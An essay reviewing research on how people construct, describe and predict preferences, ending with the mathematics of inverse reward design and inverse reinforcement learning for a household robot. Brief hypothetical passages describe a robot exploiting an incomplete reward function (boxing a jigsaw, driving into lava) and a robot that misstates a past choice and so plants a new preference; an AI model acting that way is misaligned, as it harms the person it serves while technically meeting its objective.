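Other researchers have often found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, whom Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*, repeated the procedure and found very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List tried to repeat the original work in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* and concluded that they had failed. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their blog Data Colada, that this was a misdiagnosis because the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones.

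Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies of anchoring in what people would pay or accept. They found a moderate anchoring effect, smaller than in the early reports. The effect was weaker when people were selling, or when the anchor was a different kind of quantity from the thing they were valuing. It was stronger when the anchor was not random, perhaps because people had reason to take it as a hint. Paying people for their answers made no discernible difference.

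So anchors probably do move prices, but the threefold gap for the keyboard is a poor guide to how much, because each fifth of that class contained only eleven students. The smaller effects also affect what the noise experiments can show about experience, because a study can test whether experience closes the gap between two groups only if the anchors first create one.

### What experience changes

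Plott, who had tried to discredit the reversals, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996 to explain them. It holds that people have stable preferences but may not know them until they have made choices and lived with the results. Their early choices are erratic but become consistent through practice with feedback. On this view, the casino reversals were beginners' errors, and the strict markets that removed them let people find out what they had preferred all along.

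*Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) collects some evidence that people discover existing preferences through experience. In one experiment, people's choices between gambles contradicted expected utility theory, and repeating the choices reduced these contradictions only when people got feedback. Such evidence is only suggestive, because people can learn from feedback how the experiment works rather than what their own tastes are. For example, a trader who stops reversing their preferences after losing money several times may have learned only that inconsistent choices lose money in that market.

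In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) tried to observe preferences becoming stable. They gave 84 students noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points each earned towards the students' pay. In twenty warm-up trials, some students only read descriptions of the noises, some also heard them, some made easy choices in which one noise was plainly the better deal, and some made hard choices with trade-offs. Everyone then made 45 choices between pairs of noises, listening to each one they chose, and divided 100 points among the ten noises to show how much they liked each.

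The researchers counted a violation whenever someone chose a noise that they later rated below the alternative. Among students who had heard the noises in the warm-up without choosing, violations fell from 35% in the first nine choices to 21% in the last nine. Confidence followed a different pattern, with students who had warmed up on easy choices the most sure of their preferences and those who had warmed up on hard ones the least sure. Hoeffler and Ariely suggest that easy choices gave people a false sense of knowing what they wanted.

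In a similar experiment, 39 students repeatedly chose from three microwave ovens at a time. Violations of a strict ranking fell from 60% in the first six choices to 49% in the last six, and students also chose faster. Their choices were still very inconsistent, given that someone choosing at random would violate a strict ranking about 67% of the time.

For both results, the researchers compared every choice with a rating that people gave at the end, so later choices were also closer in time to the rating. Violations would have fallen even if people's preferences had kept drifting and never settled. If preferences did settle, each person became consistent with themselves, as the anchored students were too. People can become consistent around a value they discovered or one they picked up by accident.

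Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish becoming more certain of a preference from acquiring a taste. Many people start with light, sweet beers and move on to bitter ones. The amount of bitterness they like goes up, so their preference changes rather than just becoming more certain.

### Settling too early, and fading afterwards

Delaney and colleagues show that people can also become consistent by stopping their search. They recruited 646 people online to play a game with ten invented fruits and bread, which always earned 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points that differed from player to player, and players saw only a rough estimate of a fruit's value until they bought it. The game lasted ten or twenty rounds.

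After twenty rounds, players had tried about 87% of the goods. Their choices looked stable, since 86% of players bought nothing new in the last three rounds, but 42% had not tried every fruit that was better than bread. Players had corrected guesses that were too high by buying the fruit, but had no occasion to correct guesses that were too low. As a result, their guesses about the fruits they had not tried were about 15 points too low on average.

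The experimenters assigned the values, so the players had something to discover by design, and the game cannot test whether people have such values for real foods. But it shows why stable behaviour is poor evidence that people know what they prefer. Ruth may order the same dessert for years because she likes it best, or because she has wrongly concluded that the others are worse.

If constructed preferences lasted, they would influence later choices. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) tested whether they last in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*. They asked 28 students to rate how much they would like or dislike various features of a job, such as a cubicle or a long commute, on a scale from −5 to +5. The students then chose between two imaginary offers. One had a short commute and a private office, but low pay and little holiday. The other had better pay and more holiday, but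 a longer commute and a cubicle. Straight after choosing, the students rated the features again. On average, their ratings now favoured the job they had picked by 0.95, up from 0.41 before the choice. A week later the average was 0.10, which was not significantly different from the average before the choice.

The researchers tested 82 other students with a second pair of jobs and repeated the ratings after only ten to fifteen minutes. The shift had already disappeared in three of the four groups, but it remained in the group that had accepted the cubicle and the long commute for better pay. Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation, though they wonder whether giving up comfort for money makes people think harder about the choice.

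In the first experiment, students gave less weight to the weak points of the job they had chosen, and that weight had barely recovered a week later. The jobs were also imaginary, so students did not have to keep justifying real drawbacks such as a commute. Even so, the ratings suggest that making a choice exaggerated the students' existing preferences rather than creating new ones.

This seems to conflict with the anchored prices, which lasted through nine trials. One possible reason for the difference is that people in the noise experiments had to keep naming prices, and each price reminded them of the last, whereas the students with job offers spent the interval on something else. Ariely and colleagues did not bring anyone back a week later to price the noise again, so their work doesn't show whether the effect of the anchors would have faded too.

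In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson suggest a way to combine the two results: people work out what they want by searching their memories, so a preference is neither made from nothing each time nor completely fixed. What comes to mind depends on the question and on what the person was just thinking about. For example, someone selling a house thinks first of what is good about it, while a buyer thinks first of what is wrong with it. These influences can fade quickly while the memories stay the same. The theory explains less about preferences for a food someone has never tasted, because they can only search memories of similar foods.

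### The dispute over inherent preferences

By the 2000s many researchers thought that people constructed most of their preferences. Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow*, argued that they had gone too far. He accepted that construction often matters, as some of his own best-known work had demonstrated. But he thought that much of the evidence showed only that people find it hard to judge absolute amounts and trade-offs, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. Researchers had also drawn sweeping conclusions from some of the most famous demonstrations, which used rather unusual tasks.

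Simonson proposed that people also have inherent preferences, which are stable dispositions to like or dislike things regardless of context. Someone can have one about an object that nobody has invented yet. These preferences are often dormant, and they should show most clearly when comparisons are less prominent, especially when a person experiences the thing. A dormant preference in Simonson's sense is close to an undiscovered preference. His argument fits the noise experiments fairly well, since the anchor changed the price, which people find hard to judge, but did not change the noise's rank among other annoyances.

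A journal published Simonson's article in 2008 with several replies. In one reply, *Preference construction and preference stability*, James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne objected that researchers already recognised stable preferences and could explain them without inherent ones. If Ruth constructs her answer the same way each time, from the same memories and in similar circumstances, she will keep getting the same answer. They thought it more useful to study the conditions that make preferences stable than to look for a hidden kind of preference. This is a fair point about stability, but it doesn't address Simonson's more interesting claim about how someone will react to something she has never encountered.

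Their other objection is that constructing a preference can change how much people enjoy a thing. This is more damaging to Simonson's view, because he expected context to matter least while people are experiencing the thing.

Kivetz and colleagues agreed with Simonson on the main issue but argued for a more modest version of his view. They doubted that anyone had been born with a preference about the motion-sensitive controller of the Nintendo Wii, then a new games console. But a person could have been disposed to enjoy lifelike games, and would then have preferred the controller once she tried it. They also pointed out that some demonstrations of preference construction depend on preferences people already have. For example, adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one option can make that option more popular, but only if people already agree that the decoy is worse.

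In his rejoinder, Simonson maintained that how much people will like liquorice or chilli peppers is largely settled before they first taste them, though context can mask the preference. He described a dormant preference as following from a person's other dispositions, and able to change with them while still dormant, rather than as a stored unconscious attitude. This makes the idea clearer but harder to refute. If people's reactions to chilli depend on the setting, a defender can say that the setting masked the preference, or that the preference had changed before anyone measured it.

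The version that Kivetz and his colleagues prefer is easier to test. If dispositions towards general qualities such as bitterness determine how people react to new foods, researchers who measure those dispositions first should be able to predict who will like bitter melon before anyone has tried it. Simonson examined another possible source of preferences that precedes exposure in a 2009 paper with Aner Sela on the heritability of choice and judgment.

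### A test that would separate discovery from construction

Suppose researchers find 200 people who have never eaten bitter melon and divide them at random into two groups. They give the groups different starting points, such as a high or a low price, or a sweet or a sour dish beforehand. Everyone then eats the melon several times. If $\bar{y}_{A,t}$ and $\bar{y}_{B,t}$ are the two groups' average ratings after $t$ tastings, the gap between them is

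$$D_t = \bar{y}_{A,t} - \bar{y}_{B,t}$$

If people are discovering a preference they already had, the gap $D_t$ between those with different starting points should start away from zero and shrink as they eat more melon. If the starting point has formed the preference, the gap should remain. The researchers need to compare people with different starting points because checking that each person is self-consistent would not distinguish the two cases.

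Matching averages would not be enough either, because they could match even if each person's rating were little more than a guess. So Ruth's own rating would have to stay much the same when she came back on another day, in another room, after a different dish. The researchers would also have to make sure people kept tasting, since the fruit game shows how easily they stop.

The noise experiments used much of this design. The groups had different anchors, everyone had heard the noise, and many heard it repeatedly. The gap between the groups' prices persisted, so the prices fail the test for a discovered preference. But the groups didn't differ in how they ranked the noise among other annoyances. That would make sense if a single sample had been enough to show people how much they disliked it. However, nobody was asked to rank the noise before hearing the sample, so the experiments don't show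 that people learned their ranking from listening.

In another set of experiments, people with different starting points did come to agree. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, asked 68 students to choose between a cheap backpack and a more comfortable one. Some saw pictures of dollar bills in the corners of the page, meant to make them think about price, and others saw clouds, meant to make them think about comfort. Of the students who saw dollar bills, 47% chose the cheap backpack, compared with 11% of those who saw clouds. Other students first read a list of possible backpack features, such as materials and thicknesses of padding, and for them the dollar bills no longer made the cheap backpack more popular. In two further studies, such lists also weakened the effects of wording and of decoys.

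Carlson and Bond take this as a sign that the list helps people express what they truly prefer, but it might instead have pushed everyone the same way. Only 7% of the students who read the list and saw dollar bills chose the cheap backpack, a smaller share than in either group that had not read the list, which mentioned that thin padding lets the contents jab you. Chance may also have contributed, since a typical group had fewer than twenty students. All the students read about the backpacks without wearing them.

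A good test would therefore vary the later conditions as well as the starting points, so that a shared influence could not produce the agreement. It would also have to account for the possibility that asking people about a preference changes it. Weber and Johnson cite research in which a single question about whether people intended to buy a computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months. A researcher who asks Ruth to rate the melon after every mouthful may likewise help form the preference she wants to measure. She could avoid this by asking some people only after their first tasting and others only after their tenth, so that no earlier answer influences a later one.

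## Experiments on how well people describe and predict their own preferences

Even if Ruth has a settled preference about melons, posters or the kind of home she would rent, she has to put it into words before she can give it as an instruction. If she has not yet encountered the thing, she also has to predict how she will react to it. Psychologists have tested both abilities since the 1970s, mostly by comparing what people report about themselves with what they do.

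### The reasons people give

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the best-known of these tests, in which an interviewer asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone said no when the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered.

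Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by asking themselves what could plausibly have caused it, rather than by recalling how they made it. For example, they might cite the weave of the stockings they chose but not the stockings' place on a table, because only the weave seems a plausible reason for liking them. Similarly, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may only have asked himself why anyone enjoys parties, and then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

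People also name causes that had no effect. In another of their studies, 152 students read a harrowing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. The researchers cut a description of a baby's messy crib from some students' copies. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it made the passage more moving.

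A robot that believed such explanations would learn the wrong preferences. If Ruth says she picked the stockings for their weave, it may pay extra for that weave next time. Recording only her choice would be no better, because she chose that pair because of its position and had no reason to prefer it to the others, so a robot that learns from choices has to vary where it places the options.

Nisbett also tested, with Nancy Bellows, whether people know more about their own reasons than a stranger could guess. Women read an application for a job as a counsellor, in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant and then said how each fact had influenced them. Other people, who had not read the application, guessed how such facts would influence someone.

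The readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects for judgements of intelligence, but −0.31 for judgements of how much they liked her. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relationship.) The outsiders did as well as the readers on intelligence and as badly on liking. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same common beliefs, which are right about intelligence and wrong about liking.

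If that were true in general, a robot would learn from Ruth's explanations only what it could have learned from anybody. However, each of these correlations is based on only five facts, so a figure like −0.31 means little. Critics also objected to the statistical tests, and when they reanalysed the data, they found clear signs that the readers had some access to their own reasons.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and others may have been right that something else mattered more to them. The shoppers were also judging quality, which is different from saying what they liked. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have drawn the wrong conclusion from the stockings experiment because they failed to identify what the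 shoppers were supposed to be introspecting about.

### Homes and films

A much larger set of experiments had more encouraging results. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices, each between two rental homes. The homes varied in nine features, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given each feature.

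The researchers then worked out the weights from the choices themselves. In the textbook model of such decisions, the value of a home $x$ is

$$V(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{9} w_k\, x_k$$

where $x_k$ is how the home scores on feature $k$ and $w_k$ is how much the person cares about it. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone chooses in this way. Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important feature, and found that just 40% of people followed the full formula.

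The weights people reported closely matched the weights behind their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It fell to 0.57 in a study of films, where people had to watch the trailer of one of the films they chose. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the correlations only slightly. People were less accurate in reporting which shortcuts they had used.

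This time, people also described their own weights more accurately than other participants did, even though those participants saw all of their choices and earned money for accurate descriptions. So Ruth can probably tell a robot things about how she chooses that it could not easily learn by watching her. The weights are nearly a reward function, and a robot looking for a flat could put them straight into the formula.

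The task was made easier, though, because the screen listed the nine features. When Ruth gives an instruction, she has to think of what matters herself, and she may leave something out, as she did with the jigsaw. People also saw only descriptions of the homes. Someone can know exactly how she traded size against traffic on a screen without knowing how much the traffic will bother her at night.

### What happens when people explain their tastes

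Morris and colleagues asked for explanations after people had chosen, but having to explain a preference first can change it. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about how they had chosen their university major. According to JoVE, a publisher of laboratory protocols, trained tasters for *Consumer Reports* had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45.

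The correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 among students who had not given reasons and 0.11 among those who had. Wilson and Schooler suggest that students who gave reasons wrote about qualities that are easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then gave those qualities too much weight, though they were not necessarily what made the students like the jam.

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* raises several doubts about this. Most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may not have remembered each jam clearly when they gave their reasons. In an early version of the experiment, students who wrote their reasons straight after each jam agreed more closely with the experts, but there were only five of them. The students' ratings also matched the reasons they gave, perhaps because they thought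 the researchers would check.

Wilson and his colleagues themselves raised a more basic problem, which is that someone who likes a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake. The study shows that giving reasons moved people away from the experts' preferences, but it can't show that doing so moved them away from what they would enjoy.

The same paper reports a second study, which compared 243 students' choices of university courses with earlier students' ratings of those courses. Some students gave reasons, and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups agreed less with the earlier ratings than students who did neither, though this study is open to the same objection. Wilson and Schooler suggest that rating so many features made the courses seem more alike. If a robot gave Ruth a long form to prevent omissions, her answers might therefore be complete but reflect her tastes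 less well.

*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people who analyse their reasons before choosing end up worse off by their own standards. Forty-three women looked at five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous pictures, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. Each woman then rated the posters and chose one to take home, with nobody watching.

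Of the women who had not given reasons, 95% chose a poster of a painting, compared with 64% of those who had. About three and a half weeks later, an experimenter phoned and asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and how much they liked it, among other things. On a combined scale centred on zero, the women who had given reasons averaged −0.26 and the others +0.26. Just before choosing, the two groups had liked the posters they went on to choose about equally, so the difference appeared later.

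Wilson and colleagues think the women found it easier to say what was good about the cats than about the Monet. The women adopted the opinion that their reasons implied, and it lasted long enough to determine their choice. At home they stopped analysing the picture, and their usual taste returned.

One result fits this account poorly. If giving reasons does harm by making people pick the wrong poster, women who gave reasons and still picked a painting should have been as happy as women who picked one without giving reasons. The first group averaged −0.10 and the second +0.23. The groups had only 14 and 19 members, so chance may explain the gap, and the comparison can't show much about the mechanism either way.

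Giving reasons lowered satisfaction most among women who had taken few art courses. Their satisfaction score fell from 0.21 to −0.54, compared with a fall from 0.14 to −0.02 among women who had taken more. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject have more consistent opinions about it, so whichever reasons come to mind will favor the same choice. They also expect giving reasons to do little harm when people choose something like a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and they are probably the real ones.

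There is only poor evidence that people should leave hard decisions to the unconscious mind, a lesson some popular writers have drawn from the jam study. In one early experiment, people read a jumble of facts about four imaginary cars, then either solved anagrams as a distraction or thought about their choice. The best car was chosen by 60% of those who were distracted and 25% of those who thought it over. But in a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option regardless of how they made the decision. According to the MIT Press Reader, when researchers asked people how important each feature was to them, most had chosen the car that their own answers favoured, whether or not they had deliberated.

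People seem to describe their preferences well when the options come with a list of features and those features are what they care about, as with homes, cars and can openers. They do worse with a taste or a picture, where much of what they respond to has no ready name. In those cases, a robot should probably ask Ruth how much she likes a thing, but not why. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that attending to a feeling without trying to explain it does not disturb people's attitudes the way explaining it does.

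### Approving something you did not choose

Instead of asking for reasons, a cautious robot might repeat Ruth's order back to her and wait for her to object if it has made a mistake. Experiments on choice blindness suggest that this is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that nobody was running a programme of experiments to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, and offered choice blindness as a way to do so.

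Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues published the original experiment in 2005. People saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but three times he used a card trick to hand over the face they had rejected. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) reports that people missed 308 of the 354 swaps, or 87%, and that many went on to explain a choice they had not made. When the researchers described the trick and asked people whether they would have noticed it, most were confident that they would have.

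Other researchers have found the same thing many times, and not only with faces. Hall and Johansson (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, extended the method to the taste of jam and the smell of tea. Johansson (2013) reports a later experiment with faces in which people detected no more than a third of the swaps. The experiment included a second round of choices, and people rated a face they had first rejected more highly after the experimenter had falsely presented it as their choice. If this is right, a robot that misremembers what Ruth chose, and convinces her that its version is correct, could give her a new preference.

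People can miss a swap and still keep their original preference. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applied the method to choices such as pensions. Among the responses from people who had not detected the swap, 62% still reflected their first preferences and 20% implied a significant change.

Researchers in Tübingen suspected that many people notice a swap and say nothing. A volunteer may not want to accuse the experimenter of cheating, or may not care which photograph she gets. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes their two experiments, in which 64 people chose between pictures on a computer while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The computer showed the wrong picture in eight of the thirty rounds. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked people to identify the rounds where it had happened.

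People's pupils widened at the swapped pictures even when they said nothing, and they later identified swaps they had not reported at the time. How often people detected and reported swaps depended strongly on how different the two pictures were. The researchers conclude that people are much less blind to their own choices than the earlier experiments suggested.

This is good evidence that silence exaggerates the effect, although silence may not explain all of it. Only 11 people in the first experiment had swaps that they neither reported at the time nor picked out later, too few to say much about them. A person's pupils might also react to a surprise that the person is barely aware of. People in the first experiment had to guess which photograph others had rated as more beautiful, so it tested their own tastes only indirectly.

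Ruth may fail to notice that the robot has ordered the wrong curtains, or she may notice and not want to make a fuss. Under either explanation, the robot would be wrong to treat her silence as approval. The Tübingen results suggest making it easy for her to object. In another experiment, people reported swaps more readily when the experimenter seemed less reliable, so it might help if the robot admitted that it sometimes gets orders wrong.

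### Predicting a change in taste

People also give instructions about things they do not have yet. Owning an object makes people value it more, which economists call the endowment effect. Loewenstein and Adler (1995), in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, tested whether people predict this change.

Researchers held up a mug with the university's logo in front of a class and asked about half of the students to imagine owning it. For each of a list of sums from 25 cents to $10, these students marked whether they would keep the mug or trade it for the money. Then everyone received a real mug and a similar form, with a real chance to trade. At Carnegie Mellon, students had predicted that they would want $3.73 on average to give up the mug, but once they had it they wanted $5.40. At the University of Pittsburgh, the figure rose from $3.27 to $4.56. Students who had made no prediction wanted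 slightly more, perhaps because they had no earlier figure to stay close to.

Nobody in that experiment had a reason to predict carefully. So in a second experiment, with 106 executives on a business course, some participants named their selling price for a mug before a coin toss decided whether they would get one. The price would be binding if they won the mug.

| Situation | Average value of the mug |
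|---|---|
| Already has a mug and names a selling price | $5.96 |
| Has an even chance of a mug and names a selling price in advance | $4.16 |
| Has no mug and chooses between a mug and money | $4.05 |

To measure how far people fell short, Loewenstein and Adler compared the true selling price $s$, the predicted selling price $s'$ and the value $c$ that people without a mug put on it:

$$\beta = \frac{s - s'}{s - c} = \frac{5.96 - 4.16}{5.96 - 4.05} \approx 0.94$$

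A score of 0 means foreseeing the effect of ownership perfectly, and 1 means not foreseeing it at all. These people scored close to 1, although the change was only minutes away and they had spent their lives acquiring things.

Suppose Ruth is about to inherit some china and tells her robot to accept any offer above $400. Once the china is on her shelf, she may want $570 for it. If the robot then sells it for $450 while she is out, it will have followed her instruction, but she will be upset. She described her preference correctly when she gave the instruction, but it changed afterwards. The robot could avoid this by checking with her after she has had the china for a few days.

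It is less clear that the higher price is the true one. Loewenstein and Adler mention an unpublished experiment by Kahneman and Loewenstein in which owning an object did not change how people ranked it against other objects. Their attachment showed only when they had to give the object up. Similarly, in the noise experiments, anchors changed the prices but did not change the ranking. So the mug experiments show that people mispredict what price they will ask for an object, which may not be the same as mispredicting how much they will like it. People never learn to predict this price, perhaps because they rarely have to give up something they have just acquired, and by the time they do, they may have forgotten what they thought it was worth.

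Someone predicting on another person's behalf would be in no better position. *Egocentric Empathy Gaps* argues that buyers are likely to underestimate what an object is worth to its owner, and owners to overestimate what it is worth to buyers, because people cannot fully set aside their own point of view. When Ruth's children tell the robot what to clear out of her house, they might underestimate what each thing in it is worth to her.

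Loewenstein and Adler asked whether the same bias affects stronger and slower changes, such as whether hungry people can predict what they will want after eating, and whether someone who has never been addicted can imagine withdrawal. Loewenstein later argued that people in a calm state underestimate how hunger, pain or craving will change what they want, an idea now known as the hot-cold empathy gap. It would explain why Ruth, planning the week's dinners after a large lunch, might order salads she will not want on Thursday evening.

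The mug experiments make this more plausible, but they do not test it, since nobody in them was hungry or in pain. Unlike ownership, hunger comes back every day, so a robot could compare what Ruth orders after lunch with what she eats at seven. It would have no such record for a pain she has never had. If she calmly told it never to give her strong painkillers and later begged for them, it would have to decide which request to follow, and predicting her choices more accurately would not settle that.

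### Ideal partners and real ones

Someone who lists what she wants in a partner has to describe her taste and predict how she will react to people she has not met. Researchers compare her stated preference for a trait, which is how important she says it is, with her revealed preference, which is how strongly the trait correlates with how much she likes actual people. If she says looks hardly matter but consistently prefers the better-looking people she meets, her stated preference for looks is weaker than her revealed one.

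In 2008 Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel published a study of students at speed-dating events, which became the standard example of a mismatch between the preferences people state and the choices they make. When asked beforehand, men put more emphasis on looks than women did, and women put more emphasis on earning prospects. After the students had spent a few minutes with each person, looks and earning prospects affected men's attraction about as much as women's, and individuals' stated ideals did little to predict whom they liked.

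Meetings of a few minutes are an odd test of some preferences, because nobody can learn much about a stranger's finances or loyalty in that time. Laboratories in different countries also later reported conflicting results. To settle the matter, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2025) committed to a plan of analysis and then studied 10,358 people in 43 countries and 22 languages for *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*. They found that people tend to think better of partners who match their stated ideals, though the effect is modest. This partly revises the earlier result, since a person's list of ideals partly predicts whom she will like.

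The lists were still wrong in consistent ways. Eastwick and colleagues found that both men and women underestimated how much attractiveness mattered to them, women more so than men. Men also underestimated how much a partner's earning potential mattered to them, while women overestimated it. HSE University reports that when ranking traits by importance, men placed ambition, financial security and a good job about four places too low on average, and women placed them about four places too high.

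A dating service could use these averages to correct what its customers say they want, for example by giving looks more weight than a woman asks for. But the correction would be wrong for a woman who had described her preferences accurately, and the averages don't show which customers have done so.

Revealed preferences can also mislead, and another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments helps explain why. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Some saw him act warmly and others saw him act coldly. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm one found them attractive, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. Similarly, if someone rates both how attractive her partner is and how much she likes him, her liking may have raised her rating of his attractiveness, in which case the figures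 will exaggerate how much looks matter to her. Having strangers rate his looks would avoid this.

Even a perfect measure of attraction would not show whether someone's stated preference was a mistake. If Ruth asks a dating service for someone ambitious but keeps falling for people who are not, she may have misdescribed her taste, or she may know it perfectly well and want help not following it.

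## The mathematics of a machine that infers preferences

Suppose the company that built Ruth's robot wrote a reward function for tidying. Engineers often write these functions as a weighted sum of features, like the formula for the value of a rental home. The company added 2 points for each clear surface and subtracted 0.1 points for each minute of work. Nobody at the company thought of jigsaws, and leaving a feature out of the sum has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Ruth would subtract 20 points for a broken-up jigsaw.

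| Plan | Clear surfaces | Minutes | Written reward | Value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the jigsaw in its box | 5 | 10 | 9.0 | −11.0 |
| Clear everything else | 4 | 9 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The robot puts the jigsaw in its box. It would do the same if this gained it only a hundredth of a point, or if Ruth minded a thousand times more, because any gain in a feature included in its score outweighs any loss in a feature the score leaves out. A robot that planned better would make things worse, since it would find more trades of this kind.

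### The written objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt paths, and writes a reward function that favours dirt. The robot then comes across lava. The reward function doesn't penalise lava, so the robot may drive straight into it.

The proposed remedy is for the robot to treat the written function as evidence of what the engineer wanted in the places she had in mind. Those places contained only grass and dirt, so a function that punished lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that rewarded it. The robot can therefore learn a good deal about grass and dirt from what she wrote, but nothing about lava.

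To calculate this, the robot first works out how it would have behaved in the engineer's test environment $\tilde M$ if it had followed her written weights $\tilde w$. It summarises that behaviour by its average features, $\tilde\phi$. It then considers many candidates $w$ for the weights she really had in mind, and gives each one the probability

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\; P(w)$$

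Here $w^\top\tilde\phi$ is how good the behaviour would be if $w$ were what she wanted, $\beta$ is how reliable she is at writing reward functions, and $P(w)$ is the probability the robot initially gave $w$. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the reward functions she could have written. Dividing by it stops a candidate from scoring well just because it assigns high reward to every behaviour. Since the test environment had no lava, a candidate's weight on lava doesn't affect its score, and the robot remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

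Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot judge each plan by the worst plausible candidate, because averaging over the candidates would discard this uncertainty. If the candidate scores for breaking up a jigsaw ranged from −20 to +5, Ruth's robot would plan as though the score were −20 and leave the jigsaw alone.

In tests on simulated maps, the engineer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each new map was lava. A robot that took the engineer's written function literally often drove through the lava. A second robot, which treated the function as evidence of what the engineer wanted, mostly avoided the lava, even without a feature that identified it. The second robot did worse when it first had to sort each square into a familiar type of terrain, because it could mistake lava for the target.

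A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that would have turned out well. If the company had never considered bitter melon, Ruth's robot would not serve her any, even if she would have liked it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer about whatever it is unsure of. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots that learn from people. People can attend to only so much at once, so they convey some features better than others when they teach, and the robot asks about the features they conveyed poorly. In simulations with few questions, this did up to 30.8% better than the standard method.

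Asking works only if the person knows the answer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to the lava study, assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward function. This assumption fits the jigsaw example but not the melon example.

### Inferring a reward function from choices

A robot can also infer preferences from what a person does. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of working out, from measurements of someone's behaviour over time, which reward function they are maximising. The early methods assumed that the person behaves perfectly, which leaves too many reward functions that fit the same behaviour. Even a function that scores everything at zero fits, since it makes every action equally good.

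People also make mistakes, so later methods mostly use the noisy-rational model, which assumes that people choose better options more often but not always. The probability that a person picks option $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta R(a')}}$$

where $R(a)$ is the reward of that option and the sum runs over all the options. If $\beta$ is zero, she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows, she comes closer to always picking the best. When $\beta$ is 1 and she has two options, she picks the better one 73.1% of the time if it is ahead by one point, and 95.3% of the time if it is ahead by three. The model therefore treats costly mistakes as rarer than cheap ones, which lets a robot estimate how strongly she prefers one thing to another as well as which she prefers.

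### Does Ruth mind a noisy robot?

Suppose the robot can clean in a quiet mode or in a noisy one that finishes sooner. Quiet mode is worth one point more to Ruth if she minds the noise, and noisy mode is worth one point more if she doesn't, because it saves time. With $\beta = 1$, she picks quiet mode with probability 0.731 if she minds the noise and 0.269 if she doesn't.

The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that she minds. She picks quiet mode twice, and by Bayes' rule the belief becomes

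$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.731^2}{0.5 \times 0.731^2 + 0.5 \times 0.269^2} = 0.881$$

After five quiet choices it would be 0.993.

However, suppose Ruth has never heard the noisy mode. She is guessing, and picks quiet mode with some probability $q$ that is the same whether or not she would turn out to mind. The correct calculation is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times q^2}{0.5 \times q^2 + 0.5 \times q^2} = 0.5$$

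The robot's belief should not change, however many times she picks quiet mode. But if the robot assumes she knows her own preference, its belief rises to 0.881 after two choices and 0.993 after five. More data makes this mistake worse, because the robot becomes more confident without learning anything.

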